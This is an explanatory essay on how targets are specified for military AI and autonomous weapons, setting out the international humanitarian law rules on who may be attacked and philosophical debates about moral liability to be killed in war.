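# Who counts as a valid target: specifying legitimate objectives for military AI

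## What does it mean to specify a target for a machine?

Specifying a target for a machine means stating in advance what the machine should attack or recommend for attack. The statement may be a written rule, a stored sensor pattern such as the emissions of a certain type of radar, or a set of examples from which software learns a pattern it can apply to new cases, which is called machine learning. Armed forces have specified targets for machines for decades, mainly incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mainly in places with few civilians. They now use machine learning to look for vehicles, buildings and individual people as well, including in densely populated places.

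International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs these attacks whatever technology carries them out. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to promote this law, focuses its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) on the law's principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

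Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects. They may direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives and civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities. Protection can change within seconds, for example when a soldier surrenders and becomes hors de combat (out of the fight).

The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. It applies only if the target itself is lawful, because attacking a civilian object is forbidden even when the damage would be small.

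The principle of precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. This includes target verification, which means doing everything feasible to confirm that a target is lawful before attacking it. If it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has operated since 1980 and more than twenty other states have adopted. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how the gun searches for airborne threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without operator input. Such a weapon need not contain AI. Air-defence systems mostly run on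 simple rules, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026).

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to decide on. The United States uses one, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in all of its combatant commands, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The system grew out of Project Maven, which uses image recognition to detect, classify and track objects in drone video and satellite pictures, and marks them for human analysts. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what had been possible without it. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) divides decision-support systems into those that process intelligence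 and those that nominate targets. This distinction is useful because a tool that puts one truck at the top of a target list has much more influence over who is killed than a tool that outlines trucks in a video feed.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks that civilian unless something intervenes. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person still has to believe the output and act on it before it causes harm. How much protection that person adds depends on working conditions. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's recommendations, particularly under time pressure. An operator with seconds for each recommendation may do little more than confirm it.

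The same machine can also fall on either side of the boundary, depending on a setting. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has found, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. States also disagree about simple devices. The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a weight or a presence sets them off without anyone deciding at that moment. Sari excludes them on the grounds that a mine does not compare candidates and so does not select a target.

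### From the commander's aim to the strike

The US Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026) repeats a definition of targeting as the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. The process is meant to serve a commander's objectives and involves a series of choices. Different people make these choices at different times, sometimes years before a war. Sari compares the choices to filters, each of which leaves fewer candidates than the one before.

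Specifying a target begins with an aim. A commander states what to achieve, under what circumstances and within what limits. For example, the aim might be that friendly aircraft can cross a certain stretch of coast. A category of target follows from the aim, here the enemy's air-defence radars. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, calls a group of functionally linked targets like these a "target set". The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political decision-making body, has to approve the sets.

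Engineers and intelligence staff then have to turn the category into a target profile, the set of sensor or data conditions under which a system treats something as a target. For a vehicle the profile might consist of a shape, a heat signature and a speed. For a radar it might be a pattern of emissions. (How anyone gets from a legal category to such conditions is a subject of its own.)

Matches are seldom perfect, so somebody also has to set a confidence threshold, the score at or above which the system reports a match or acts on it. The closest equivalent in NATO's procedures for human decision-makers is positive identification, which requires "reasonable certainty" that the thing in view is a valid military objective, in both function and location. Software needs a numerical threshold, but NATO's definition doesn't express reasonable certainty as a percentage.

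The remaining step is to approve the particular strike. In NATO's deliberate targeting process, intelligence staff check the information about a candidate target, and a board that includes legal advisers validates it. The commander then adds it to a prioritised list, which amounts to a formal order to engage. Whoever carries out the attack must still positively identify the target first. If a target appears unexpectedly, staff carry out a shortened version of the same kinds of check. NATO also cautions that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack, and that a legal assessment must come before any engagement.

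Autonomous weapons change the last of these choices most. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Its operators choose the area in advance, and the weapon carries a library of hostile radar signatures. After launch, it compares the radar signals it detects with the library and attacks any match without human confirmation. The operators don't approve each strike individually, but have in effect approved strikes on every radar that turns out to match. Blanchard and Bruun describe this arrangement as a general human decision that the weapon "particularizes" during the attack. Sari concludes from it that target selection is never wholly automatic, since people choose the category within which the machine selects a particular target.

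With a decision-support system, a person still approves each strike, but the earlier choices shape which recommendations that person sees. The system never recommends a building that falls below the threshold, and the officer reviewing its recommendations may not know the building was ever considered.

### Learning from labelled examples

Many recent systems get their target profiles through supervised learning. Developers collect examples, say 100,000 aerial photographs of vehicles, and people label each one "military truck" or "other". The label is the answer the developers want the software to give. A model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, takes a photograph and produces a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the numbers so that the scores move closer to the labels.

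In symbols, let x₁ to xₙ be the photographs and y₁ to yₙ their labels, with 1 for a military truck and 0 for anything else. Let f(xᵢ) be the model's score for photograph i, and let L be a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. Training searches for the settings of f that make the average penalty as small as possible:

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This expression contains no term for law or military advantage. These can influence the finished model only through the choice of photographs and the people who labeled them.

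The model can then make two kinds of error. A false positive is a match where there should be none, such as a farmer's truck that scores as military. A false negative is a miss, such as a military truck that scores as civilian. Lowering the confidence threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives. People who have only seen a headline accuracy figure may be surprised by how many of the flagged trucks are civilian. Suppose 1,000 trucks use a road, and 50 of them carry soldiers. With a high threshold, the system flags 40 of those 50 and 19 of the 950 civilian trucks. It has classified 971 of the 1,000 trucks correctly, which is 97 per cent accuracy, but 19 of the 59 flagged trucks, nearly a third, are civilian. With a lower threshold, it might catch 48 of the 50 but also flag 95 civilian trucks, so that two thirds of the flagged trucks are civilian. This happens because civilian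 trucks are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces many false positives.

Choosing the threshold requires a moral judgment that statistics cannot settle. A false negative may let through soldiers who will kill people on the other side, and a false positive may kill a family. The person who weighs these harms against each other may be a software engineer who will never see the road. The figures also hold only for conditions like those in the training photographs. AI systems tend to fail in environments their developers did not prepare them for, as Blanchard and Bruun note, and an enemy has every reason to create such environments.

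### Three things called an "objective"

The word "objective" means something different in each of the professions involved, so their members can easily misunderstand each other. For a commander, it is the military effect to achieve. For a lawyer, a military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. For a machine-learning engineer, the objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as the average penalty above.

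The ICRC's example of utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers can be extended to show how the meanings of "target" differ. A commander wants to stop reinforcements from reaching the front. Engineers train a model on photographs of that type of truck, and it learns to recognise the type very well. On Monday one of the trucks carries soldiers forward. The model gives it a high score, the law allows an attack on it, and destroying it would serve the commander's purpose. On Tuesday the same truck carries a family away from the fighting. It scores as high as before, but it is no longer a military objective, and destroying it would not delay the reinforcements. A city bus full of troops heading to the front scores close to zero, even though attacking it would be lawful and would serve the commander's purpose. An enemy radar on another front is also a military objective, but destroying it would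 not stop the reinforcements.

More accurate training does not help with the family's truck, because a better model of the same kind would identify it more reliably. The label is "truck of this type", and the family's truck is of this type, so the high score on Tuesday is not an error by the measure the engineers chose.

### A description in advance, a judgement at the time

The size of this gap depends on what the machine is meant to detect. Objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, tend to keep the same legal status from one hour to the next. The ICRC observes that a weapon set to respond to the signature of a particular enemy submarine is unlikely to be triggered by a merchant ship. A hotel where troops are staying, or a bridge they are about to cross, is a military objective only because of circumstances that may end before the weapon arrives. People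 are harder still to classify, since a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender and a soldier raising one to fire can look much alike to a sensor.

Lawyers disagree about what this means for target verification. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal assessment when they activate an autonomous weapon, and that the assessment must cover every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period of its operation. This keeps the judgement with people, but the ICRC itself argues that they can foresee enough only under strict limits on where, for how long and against what the weapon operates. Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully discharge it before that person or object has come into view. This seems closer to what verification ordinarily means. It also means that part of the check must happen when there may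 be only the machine to carry it out.

Both positions start from the same difficulty. "Valid target" is a legal judgement about a particular person or thing at a particular moment. It is also a moral judgement, since philosophers dispute whether everyone the law allows to be attacked has lost the right not to be killed. A machine, however, receives a general description that people wrote or assembled earlier without knowing whom it would match.

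## Whom does the law of war allow to be attacked?

International humanitarian law (IHL) divides people in a war into members of armed forces and civilians. Members of armed forces may be attacked at any time unless they are hors de combat. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers call targeting status-based when it depends on the group a person belongs to, and conduct-based when it depends on what the person is doing.

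These rules are fairly easy to apply when two uniformed national armies fight each other, but much harder when a state fights an armed group whose members wear ordinary clothes and live among the people the group governs.

Suppose rebels control a valley and are at war with the national government. The army is watching four people. A fighter with a rifle stands guard at the rebels' camp. A clerk collects taxes for the rebels in the valley's main town. A villager who mostly farms drives a truckload of ammunition to the rebels' front line once a month. Another fighter lies badly wounded in a house behind the front.

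### Soldiers of a state

Whether a regular soldier may be attacked depends almost entirely on membership in the armed forces. National law determines who is a member, and uniforms and units make membership visible. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) concludes that these members are not civilians, whatever work they do. The guidance sets out the ICRC's reading of the law, which the ICRC developed over five meetings with 40 to 50 legal experts at each, and it does not bind states.

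According to the US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), soldiers remain lawful targets while they queue for a meal, relax or sleep. The manual also cites a 2003 instruction card from the US 101st Airborne Division in Iraq, which describes an unarmed enemy soldier who sees an American and does nothing but stare. The response given on the card was to shoot, because the soldier belonged to a force that the United States had declared hostile.

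The department justifies this rule by arguing that soldiers share in the hostile intent of their organisation, and that the organisation can give them a combat role at any time, whatever their usual job. Medical and religious personnel are exceptions. Other soldiers regain civilian protection when they leave active duty and return to civilian life.

As a result, a person's employer can matter more than the job. A uniformed clerk in the national army's pay office may lawfully be attacked at her desk, but a civilian in the finance ministry who raises money for the same army may not. (Whether she has done anything to forfeit her right to life is a separate, moral question.) The Department of Defense also regards a US president as a legitimate target in wartime, because the president commands the armed forces, but not a monarch whose role is ceremonial.

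### Who belongs to an armed group?

No national law defines who belongs to a rebel movement. Melzer observes that such a movement, like a state, has both fighters and people who do political, administrative or humanitarian work. Only the fighting wing corresponds to an army. People belong to that wing if they have a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding acts of direct participation in hostilities.

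Someone in such a role may be attacked at any time, like a soldier. This includes a recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight but who has not yet done so. It does not include recruiters, financiers or propagandists, or people who buy, smuggle, make or maintain weapons outside specific operations. They remain civilians, though their work can put them near things the enemy may lawfully bomb.

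Under this test, the army may attack the guard while he is on duty, asleep or visiting his parents, but it may not attack the tax clerk. Melzer ties membership to function mainly because of the risk of mistakes. Armed groups are informal and secretive, and attackers who judge membership by family ties or loose affiliation will kill people who have never fought.

The Department of Defense defines membership of an armed group more broadly than Melzer does. It accepts formal signs of membership, such as a rank, an oath or a name on a list, but it also recognises "functional" members who never formally joined. Signs of functional membership include following the leaders' directions, taking a direct part in hostilities often or intensively enough, and doing work like that of a state's combat, combat support or combat service support troops. This last sign covers much of the supply and transport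 work that Melzer treats as civilian.

The guard is also a member on this view. The clerk's position is uncertain. Soldiers do not usually collect taxes, which suggests that she is outside the armed group, but she follows its leaders' directions. If she also pays the fighters' wages, her work resembles that of an army pay office, and the case for treating her as a member is stronger.

The main argument for the wider view is equal treatment. Just Security's *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group*, a generally sympathetic analysis of the US position, points out that under the ICRC's test, an army's supply staff may be attacked but people doing the same work for a rebel group may not. Someone who makes roadside bombs for the group every day would remain a civilian unless the bombs were for a specific operation or the person also did other work that counted. The experts the ICRC consulted could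 not agree on bomb-makers.

The main argument against the US approach concerns the evidence it allows. The Department of Defense's list of possible signs includes using the group's safe houses, travelling along its secret routes, and travelling with its members in remote places. Just Security notes that the department supports many of these signs with US court cases about detention at Guantanamo Bay. A state may detain people whom it may not kill, and American judges tend to defer to the government on national security. In a valley that rebels govern, people uninvolved in the fighting may also have little choice but to use the rebels' guesthouses and roads.

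The equal-treatment argument is much stronger for attacking the bomb-maker than for attacking the tax clerk. A state's tax officials are civilians, so treating the two sides alike would protect the rebels' clerk too. The argument that a group can send any member to fight is also more convincing for a cook who lives in the camp and has trained with a rifle than for a clerk in a town office. It would apply to the clerk only if the rebels actually sent their office staff to the front.

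The two views differ again over how someone leaves the group. Suppose the guard gives up fighting for good and takes a job in the tax office. For Melzer he becomes a civilian, because he no longer has a combat function. The Department of Defense requires a clear break with the group and expects him to demonstrate it to the opposing forces, for example by joining a reconciliation programme and swearing loyalty to the government. Just Security calls this unrealistic for people who still live under the group's control, as the former guard does.

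### What counts as taking a direct part

The villager apparently belongs to no organisation, so whether he may be attacked depends on what he does. Melzer holds that direct participation consists of specific acts, each of which must meet three criteria.

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that are protected from attack. A failed ambush still counts because the harm need only be likely. Unarmed work can also count, such as clearing the enemy's mines or reporting its troops' positions so that others can attack them. Refusing to act as an army's informant does not count, whatever the motive.

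Direct causation means that the act must cause the harm in a single step, or form an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. Planting a roadside bomb meets this test, but buying the parts or assembling them in a workshop generally does not, even though there could be no explosion without these steps. In a drone strike, the person who marks the target and the radio operator who passes on the order both take a direct part, although neither would cause harm alone. Physical distance is not decisive, so a drone operator can take a direct part from far away, while a civilian who brings food to fighters in a trench does not.

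Belligerent nexus means that the act must be designed to support one party to the conflict against another. A gang that robs an army convoy to sell the fuel harms the army directly, but it is not acting for the rebels. The criterion concerns the act's objective purpose, not the participant's state of mind, which soldiers cannot reliably judge during a fight.

The villager meets all three criteria when he takes ammunition to rebels firing from the front line. He would not meet all three if he took it from a factory to a port for shipment to a distant storehouse, because the link to any particular fighting would be too remote. The army could still attack the truck, since it is a military objective, but would have to count his probable death as civilian harm when judging proportionality.

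The civilian driver loses his protection from attack only for as long as the act lasts. The act includes the drive to the front and the drive home, and it can include preparation for that particular delivery. His protection returns once he has left the operation and gone back to other activities. If a drone crew recognises him in his field the next morning, it may not attack him, although the police may arrest him and a court may try him.

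Critics call this a "revolving door", because the same man can pass in and out of protection every month. Melzer defends the result as "an integral part, not a malfunction" of the law, since a civilian's past acts do not reliably show what he will do next. This protection has a limit, because repeated participation can be evidence of a continuous combat function. Driving once a month does not settle whether a man has such a function. A farmer who agrees to each trip when the rebels ask is probably still a civilian, while their regular driver, who has a standing duty to supply the front, may not be.

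The Department of Defense rejects revolving-door protection. It could treat the villager as a functional member of the group because he does transport work for it, or as a civilian who has not permanently stopped taking part in hostilities. Either way, an army that followed this approach could conclude that it may lawfully attack him in his field.

### The Israeli judgment on targeted killings

In *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*, Israel's Supreme Court had to decide how long a person's participation in hostilities lasts. The case concerned the government's policy of killing members of Palestinian armed organisations. By the petitioners' count, the policy had killed close to 300 members and about 150 civilians near them by the end of 2005. Barak (2006) gave the leading opinion.

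The government asked the court to recognise "unlawful combatants" as a third category, besides combatants and civilians. They would be open to attack like soldiers but would have no right to prisoner-of-war status. Barak found too little support for this category in existing law. He held that the members of these organisations did not meet the conditions for being combatants, so they were civilians, and the army could attack them only for such time as they took a direct part in hostilities.

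Barak then read "for such time" broadly. A person who takes part once or sporadically and then breaks away regains protection, but someone who has made an armed organisation his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts for it remains unprotected between those acts, because his rest is "nothing other than preparation for the next hostility". Cases between these two must be decided individually.

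This account starts from a different point than most others. Huston (2018), in *Attacking Armed Groups*, considers the difference between members of armed groups and civilians who take part in hostilities the most important part of the debate. Melzer also distinguishes the two, and objects that soldiers cannot reliably tell whether a civilian who is not currently doing anything hostile intends to fight again. For the guard, both approaches usually give the same result. The exception is a new recruit who has trained but not yet done anything hostile. Melzer would already count him as a member, but he has not begun the chain of acts that Barak describes.

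The clerk keeps her protection under the judgment, since Barak classes financial and general logistical help as indirect participation. The villager loses his when he drives ammunition to the place where fighters will use it. Barak leaves the villager's status between trips to be decided case by case. The judgment goes further than the Red Cross reading by counting civilians who willingly act as human shields as direct participants. Melzer generally counts them only when they physically obstruct an operation, for example by giving cover to fighters in a street.

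The court held that targeted killing is lawful in some cases and unlawful in others. It required thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities, and an independent investigation after the attack. Any harm to bystanders had to be proportionate. The court also ruled out an attack where soldiers could use a less harmful means, such as arrest, without excessive risk. Barak derived this condition from Israeli domestic law.

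Melzer similarly argues that attackers may use no more force than they need, although the ICRC's experts disagreed sharply about whether IHL ever requires capture. If the villager had to pass through an army checkpoint on his way to the front, soldiers might well be able to stop the truck and arrest him. An army may therefore have a legal reason not to kill someone even when the rules on distinction allow it to attack him.

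### People who are out of the fight

The badly wounded fighter belonged to the rebels' fighting wing yesterday and may rejoin it next month, but he is protected now because his wounds have put him out of the fight. Fighters who have surrendered or been captured are protected too. Article 3, common to all four Geneva Conventions, protects all of them in civil wars, and Barak treats it as binding on every state. The wounded fighter is therefore protected under all three legal views.

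A wound is not enough by itself. A fighter with a bandaged arm who is still shooting remains a target, and one who is hors de combat loses protection by committing a hostile act or trying to escape. If the wounded man recovers and goes back to his unit, he is open to attack again. Retreat is also different from surrender. Fighters who withdraw after an ambush are still taking part in it, even with their backs to the enemy. (Telling the two apart is a serious problem for a machine.)

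### How sure must the attacker be?

Attackers seldom know for certain whether a person is a lawful target. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Melzer applies a similar presumption to conduct, so an attacker who is unsure whether a civilian's activity amounts to direct participation in hostilities must assume that it does not.

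The United States has not ratified the protocol and for years rejected the presumption. *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, recounts the US concern that defenders might stop separating their fighters from civilians and that fighters might exploit the presumption by posing as civilians. In 2023 the Department of Defense changed its position. Commanders must now presume that people are protected unless "the information available at the time indicates" that they are lawful targets.

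This leaves open how strong the indication must be, a problem raised in another commentary in the Lieber Institute's series. Other formulas are no more exact. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information. NATO's rule on positive identification requires "reasonable certainty". A 2022 US Army legal handbook, which the Lieber Institute also discusses, requires commanders to act in good faith on the information they have. Civil courts often use the lower and clearer standard of "more likely than not".

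The choice of standard can decide whether the villager lives. Suppose he also uses the truck to carry rice to villages near the front. One evening he sets out in that direction, and analysts put the chance that he is carrying ammunition at 60 per cent. A more-likely-than-not test would allow an attack, but a test of reasonable certainty, as ordinarily understood, would not. A 40 per cent chance that the load is rice also looks like substantial doubt, although the British formula does not specify this. Under a good-faith test, the answer depends on what the commander honestly concludes, so two honest commanders could disagree. An army that attacked a hundred trucks on evidence of this strength would expect about forty of them to be carrying rice.

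Melzer argues that the certainty the law requires varies with the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm that a mistake in either direction would cause. Soldiers with a truck speeding towards their post may have to act on less certainty than a drone crew that can follow the villager for another hour. Barak requires a high degree of certainty for the planned killing of a named person and places a heavy burden of proof on the attacking army. Just Security adds that when an attack rests on status, the army can usually take its time, because the target will still be a member tomorrow.

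Doubt can also arise at different stages of verifying a target, which Sari divides into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding its legal meaning, and establishing which person or object the attack will hit. The army might have a reliable informant who says the villager will carry ammunition on Thursday, and might be right that this amounts to direct participation, but still kill the wrong man if the villager's cousin has borrowed the truck.

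### When membership is the right thing to look for

The three views classify the four people as follows.

| Person | Red Cross test | US membership view | Israeli judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | Member; open to attack until he gives up his combat role | Member; open to attack until he clearly breaks with the group | Civilian; open to attack throughout a chain of hostile acts |
| Tax clerk | Civilian; loses protection only while she takes a direct part | Uncertain; more likely a member if her work supports the fighters | Civilian; loses protection only while she takes a direct part |
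| Villager | Civilian; open to attack on each run and on the way home, or at any time if he has become the group's regular driver | Probably open to attack between runs, until he stops for good | Civilian; open to attack on each run, with the time between runs a matter for case-by-case decision |
| Wounded fighter | Protected while he is out of the fight | Protected while he is out of the fight | Protected while he is out of the fight |

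Because the law relies on membership for some people and on conduct for others, a targeting system that tracks group membership is not always legally wrong. Software that could always tell which organisation a person belonged to would be almost enough to identify lawful targets in a national army. It would still need to exclude medical and religious personnel and anyone hors de combat, but it would be right to flag an army cook.

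In the valley, the same software would put the guard and the tax clerk on one list, because both belong to the rebel movement. If the Red Cross test is correct, including the clerk is a serious legal error. The software would also miss the villager on the night he drives to the front, because he belongs to no group.

Software that detected only hostile acts would flag the villager and not the clerk, but it would miss the guard while he slept in his tent. All three views allow the army to attack him there if he regularly takes part in the rebels' attacks.

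## Is everyone who may lawfully be attacked also morally liable to be killed?

The law lets the government's army shoot the rebel guard in his sleep, whether the rebels took up arms to drive out a minority or to stop the government from massacring one. A soldier who wants to know whether killing the guard would be right, as well as legal, might think the rebels' reason for fighting matters a great deal. Philosophers ask whether the guard is morally liable to be killed, meaning that he has lost his right not to be killed, so killing him would not wrong him.

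### Walzer's case for moral equality

The view closest to the law is the moral equality of combatants, which the American political theorist Michael Walzer defended in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The Open University's course *The moral equality of combatants* reprints the central passage, in which Walzer writes that soldiers hate the men who shoot at them but on reflection see "poor sods, just like me", trapped in a war they did not make. The enemy's war may be a crime, but "their war is not their crime". Soldiers on every side therefore have the same licence to kill each other and must obey the same prohibitions, such as the one against killing the wounded. The course adds that Vitoria and Grotius, two classical theorists of just war, arguably did not hold this view.

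Blamelessness alone cannot explain why anyone may kill these soldiers, since children are blameless too. Walzer also claims that people lose their right to life by becoming dangerous. In passages quoted in McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), he holds that soldiers lose it "because they pose a danger to other people", even though they "have committed no crime". On his view, civilians keep it because they endanger nobody. "Innocent" in this tradition means harmless, from the Latin *nocentes*, those who injure.

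On this view, the guard may be attacked, but not the tax clerk. Much of the view's appeal is that a commander can apply it without knowing how the war began.

### McMahan's objection

Outside war, hardly anyone believes that being dangerous is enough to forfeit the right to life. If a man attacks his neighbour with a knife and the neighbour picks up an axe in self-defence, the attacker does not gain a right to kill him. Walzer agrees about ordinary crime. A bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun is a murderer, even if he fired to save his own life, because he had no right to rob the bank. Since Walzer also calls aggression a crime, McMahan asks why the soldiers of an invading army should be any different.

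Walzer answers that the robber chose to rob, while states use law, patriotism and persuasion to get soldiers to fight. McMahan thinks Walzer exaggerates these pressures, but his main reply is that they excuse soldiers for fighting without making it permissible. A nurse who gives a fatal injection from a bottle that someone else mislabelled is not to blame, but the patient still had a right to live.

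Surprise attacks are a harder case for Walzer's criterion. Soldiers asleep in the barracks of a country with no plans for war endanger nobody. The criterion implies that invaders would wrong these soldiers by killing them in bed, but not by killing them an hour later, once they had run for their rifles. One could answer that the sleeping soldiers would fight if attacked, but so would many civilians.

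McMahan's own criterion is that moral responsibility for an unjust threat makes people liable to be killed, whether or not they pose the threat themselves. He draws it from an imagined case. A villain implants a device in a kidnapped woman's brain that forces her to hunt down a certain man. The villain later has an accident, depends on a respirator, and cannot call her off. As she closes in, the man can save himself by shooting her, or by taking the respirator's battery to power a car and escape. McMahan argues that he should take the battery, even though the woman is the one threatening him, because the villain is responsible for the fact that somebody must die.

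It follows that soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion have not forfeited their right not to be killed. The invaders wrong these soldiers by killing them, even if the killing complies with every rule of IHL. McMahan developed this view at length in *Killing in War* (2009). Lefkowitz (2010), in *Jus in Bello through the Lens of Individual Moral Responsibility*, notes that it conflicts with several principles of the dominant theory, including the moral equality of combatants.

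Walzer also observes that war, unlike robbery, has rules, which might suggest that fighting is permissible for anyone who follows them. McMahan replies with a story about the philosopher Derek Parfit's mother, whose boat was held up by bandits on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their code let them take only half of anyone's property, so they asked her to choose between her engagement ring and her wedding ring. Following the code made the robbery less bad but did not make it permissible.

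### Responsibility without blame

A person can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. A careful driver whose car skids towards a pedestrian is responsible for the danger because she chose to drive, knowing that driving carries some risk. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, reports that in McMahan's later work a person escapes responsibility only if he could not have known that his action risked contributing to the threat.

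Responsibility also comes in degrees, which affects how much force is proportionate. McMahan argues that in the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition could permissibly inflict whatever harm was necessary on Iraq's Republican Guard, who were well-paid volunteers loyal to the regime. But he argues that it may have had to accept greater risks to its own troops to spare conscripts, whom the regime had forced into the desert by threatening them and their families.

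Some civilians can be liable too. In 1954 executives of the United Fruit Company persuaded the US government to organise a coup in Guatemala. The company then got back land that the elected government had nationalised. McMahan considers the executives at least as responsible for the killing as the soldiers who did it. He thinks attacking the executives might have been better than attacking the soldiers, if it would have prevented the coup just as well.

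### Lazar's dilemma

Lazar argues that McMahan cannot set the bar for responsibility anywhere that gives acceptable results.

If only people who are to blame for an unjust threat are liable to be killed, many soldiers on the unjust side are not liable. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only 60 to 80 aircraft, so most of the crew never directly threaten anyone. Other soldiers have good excuses. Iraqi conscripts faced the death penalty for desertion, and governments conceal or distort their reasons for war. Lazar doubts that an average nineteen-year-old can settle questions about just cause on which experts disagree, and adds that people whose families are in danger deserve some latitude in judging the evidence. An army with a just cause would therefore kill many people who had kept their right to life, and it could not tell which ones. Such an army ought not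 to fight at all, so setting the bar for liability this high leads in practice to pacifism.

Suppose instead that the bar for liability is low, so that any voluntary contribution with foreseeable risks is enough. The carrier's crew are now liable, but so are taxpayers, voters, and perhaps the maths teacher whose pupil became a gunner. Lazar imagines a country that can defeat an aggressor either by losing 20,000 lives on its own side, or by bombing the aggressor's economic and political institutions and losing none. The bombing would kill 90,000 civilians, of whom 18,000 are children who bear no responsibility. If the 72,000 adults are liable, their deaths do not count against the bombing. The comparison is then between 18,000 deaths and 20,000, which favours the bombing.

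McMahan at first required blame for liability to be killed, but he later lowered the standard, partly because the higher one threatened to make just wars impossible to fight. Lazar objects that McMahan now applies the low standard to soldiers and a high one to civilians. *Duty and Liability* (2012) makes the opposite criticism of *Killing in War*, arguing that McMahan's responsibility condition is too restrictive as an account of who is liable.

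### McMahan's reply

McMahan (2011) argues in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* that liability depends only partly on responsibility. It also depends on how great and how likely the wrongful harm is, how much the person contributes to it, whether they do so intentionally, recklessly or negligently, what excuses they have, whether others are more responsible, and how much harming them would reduce the danger.

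Soldiers and civilians differ widely on these measures. Most soldiers who go armed into a war zone are prepared to kill, and those who never kill are mostly lucky. The carrier's planes could not fly without its support crew. One citizen's vote, by contrast, almost never changes anything, and taxes are compulsory and pay mostly for worthwhile things. McMahan compares most civilians to ordinary motorists and most soldiers to a motorist who is looking for a particular person to run over. Killing the 72,000 adults would also work mainly by terrifying the survivors into surrender. McMahan suggests that using people this way may require that they be really culpable.

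Some soldiers are not morally liable to be killed. McMahan supposes a war in which about 95 per cent of the soldiers on the unjust side are liable. An opponent who reasonably believes this may shoot a soldier on that side without knowing anything else about him. The deaths of the other 5 per cent resemble those of bystanders killed unintentionally in an attack. Soldiers who pose no threat have also chosen to look as if they do, like a practical joker who pretends to be about to commit murder.

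The reply is convincing for a rifleman and a voter. It helps less with a conscript cook or a civilian weapons scientist, where the six considerations support different conclusions. The 95 per cent figure is also an assumption, and the true figure in any war would depend on where one set the threshold. Lazar had already rejected the comparison with bystanders, arguing that someone who aims at a man's head and pulls the trigger intends to kill him, however responsible that man is.

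McMahan insists that liability depends on what a person does, never on membership of a group. He compares liability by membership to the reasoning of a terrorist who thinks any Israeli Jew is a fair target. The 95 per cent argument nevertheless uses membership as evidence of liability. It treats the uniform as a proxy feature, a measurable property that stands in for liability, but the uniform is a good proxy only when the wearer's side is in the wrong.

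### Can soldiers agree to be targets?

In *War by Agreement*, Benbaji and Statman (2019) accept much of McMahan's account of what morality would require if there were no rules of war, but they argue that the rules change what morality requires.

They model their argument on traffic. A driver meets a sudden danger and can survive only by swerving into the oncoming lane, where she will kill another driver. Most people think she must stay in her own lane and die. If the same two drivers meet in the Sahara, where there are no lanes, she may swerve. Although lanes are only a convention, a driver who kills someone by leaving hers has done something much closer to homicide than to a traffic offence.

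Benbaji and Statman argue that a convention has this power if it meets three conditions. People must be able to expect in advance that they will benefit from it. It must be fair, so a bargain in which slaves promise obedience in return for fewer beatings would not qualify. And most people must follow it.

They claim that equality between soldiers passes the test. States need armies that obey quickly if they are to deter attack, and a pilot who demands proof of a just cause before every mission makes defence slower and more costly. Both sides must also be able to check during the war whether the rules are being followed. If soldiers could kill only opponents who lacked a just cause, each side would see every death among its own troops as a crime and retaliate. So states agree to leave the justice of the war to politicians. Under this agreement, anyone who becomes a soldier gives up the right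 not to be killed by enemy soldiers and gains permission to kill them, which makes combatant status a moral fact created by people. The same agreement protects civilians, including some who would otherwise be liable to be killed.

McMahan objects that taking a risk is different from giving consent. Someone who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood at night does not permit muggers to attack them. A Pole who enlisted in 1939 might have worn a uniform to draw German fire away from civilians, without giving the Germans permission to shoot him.

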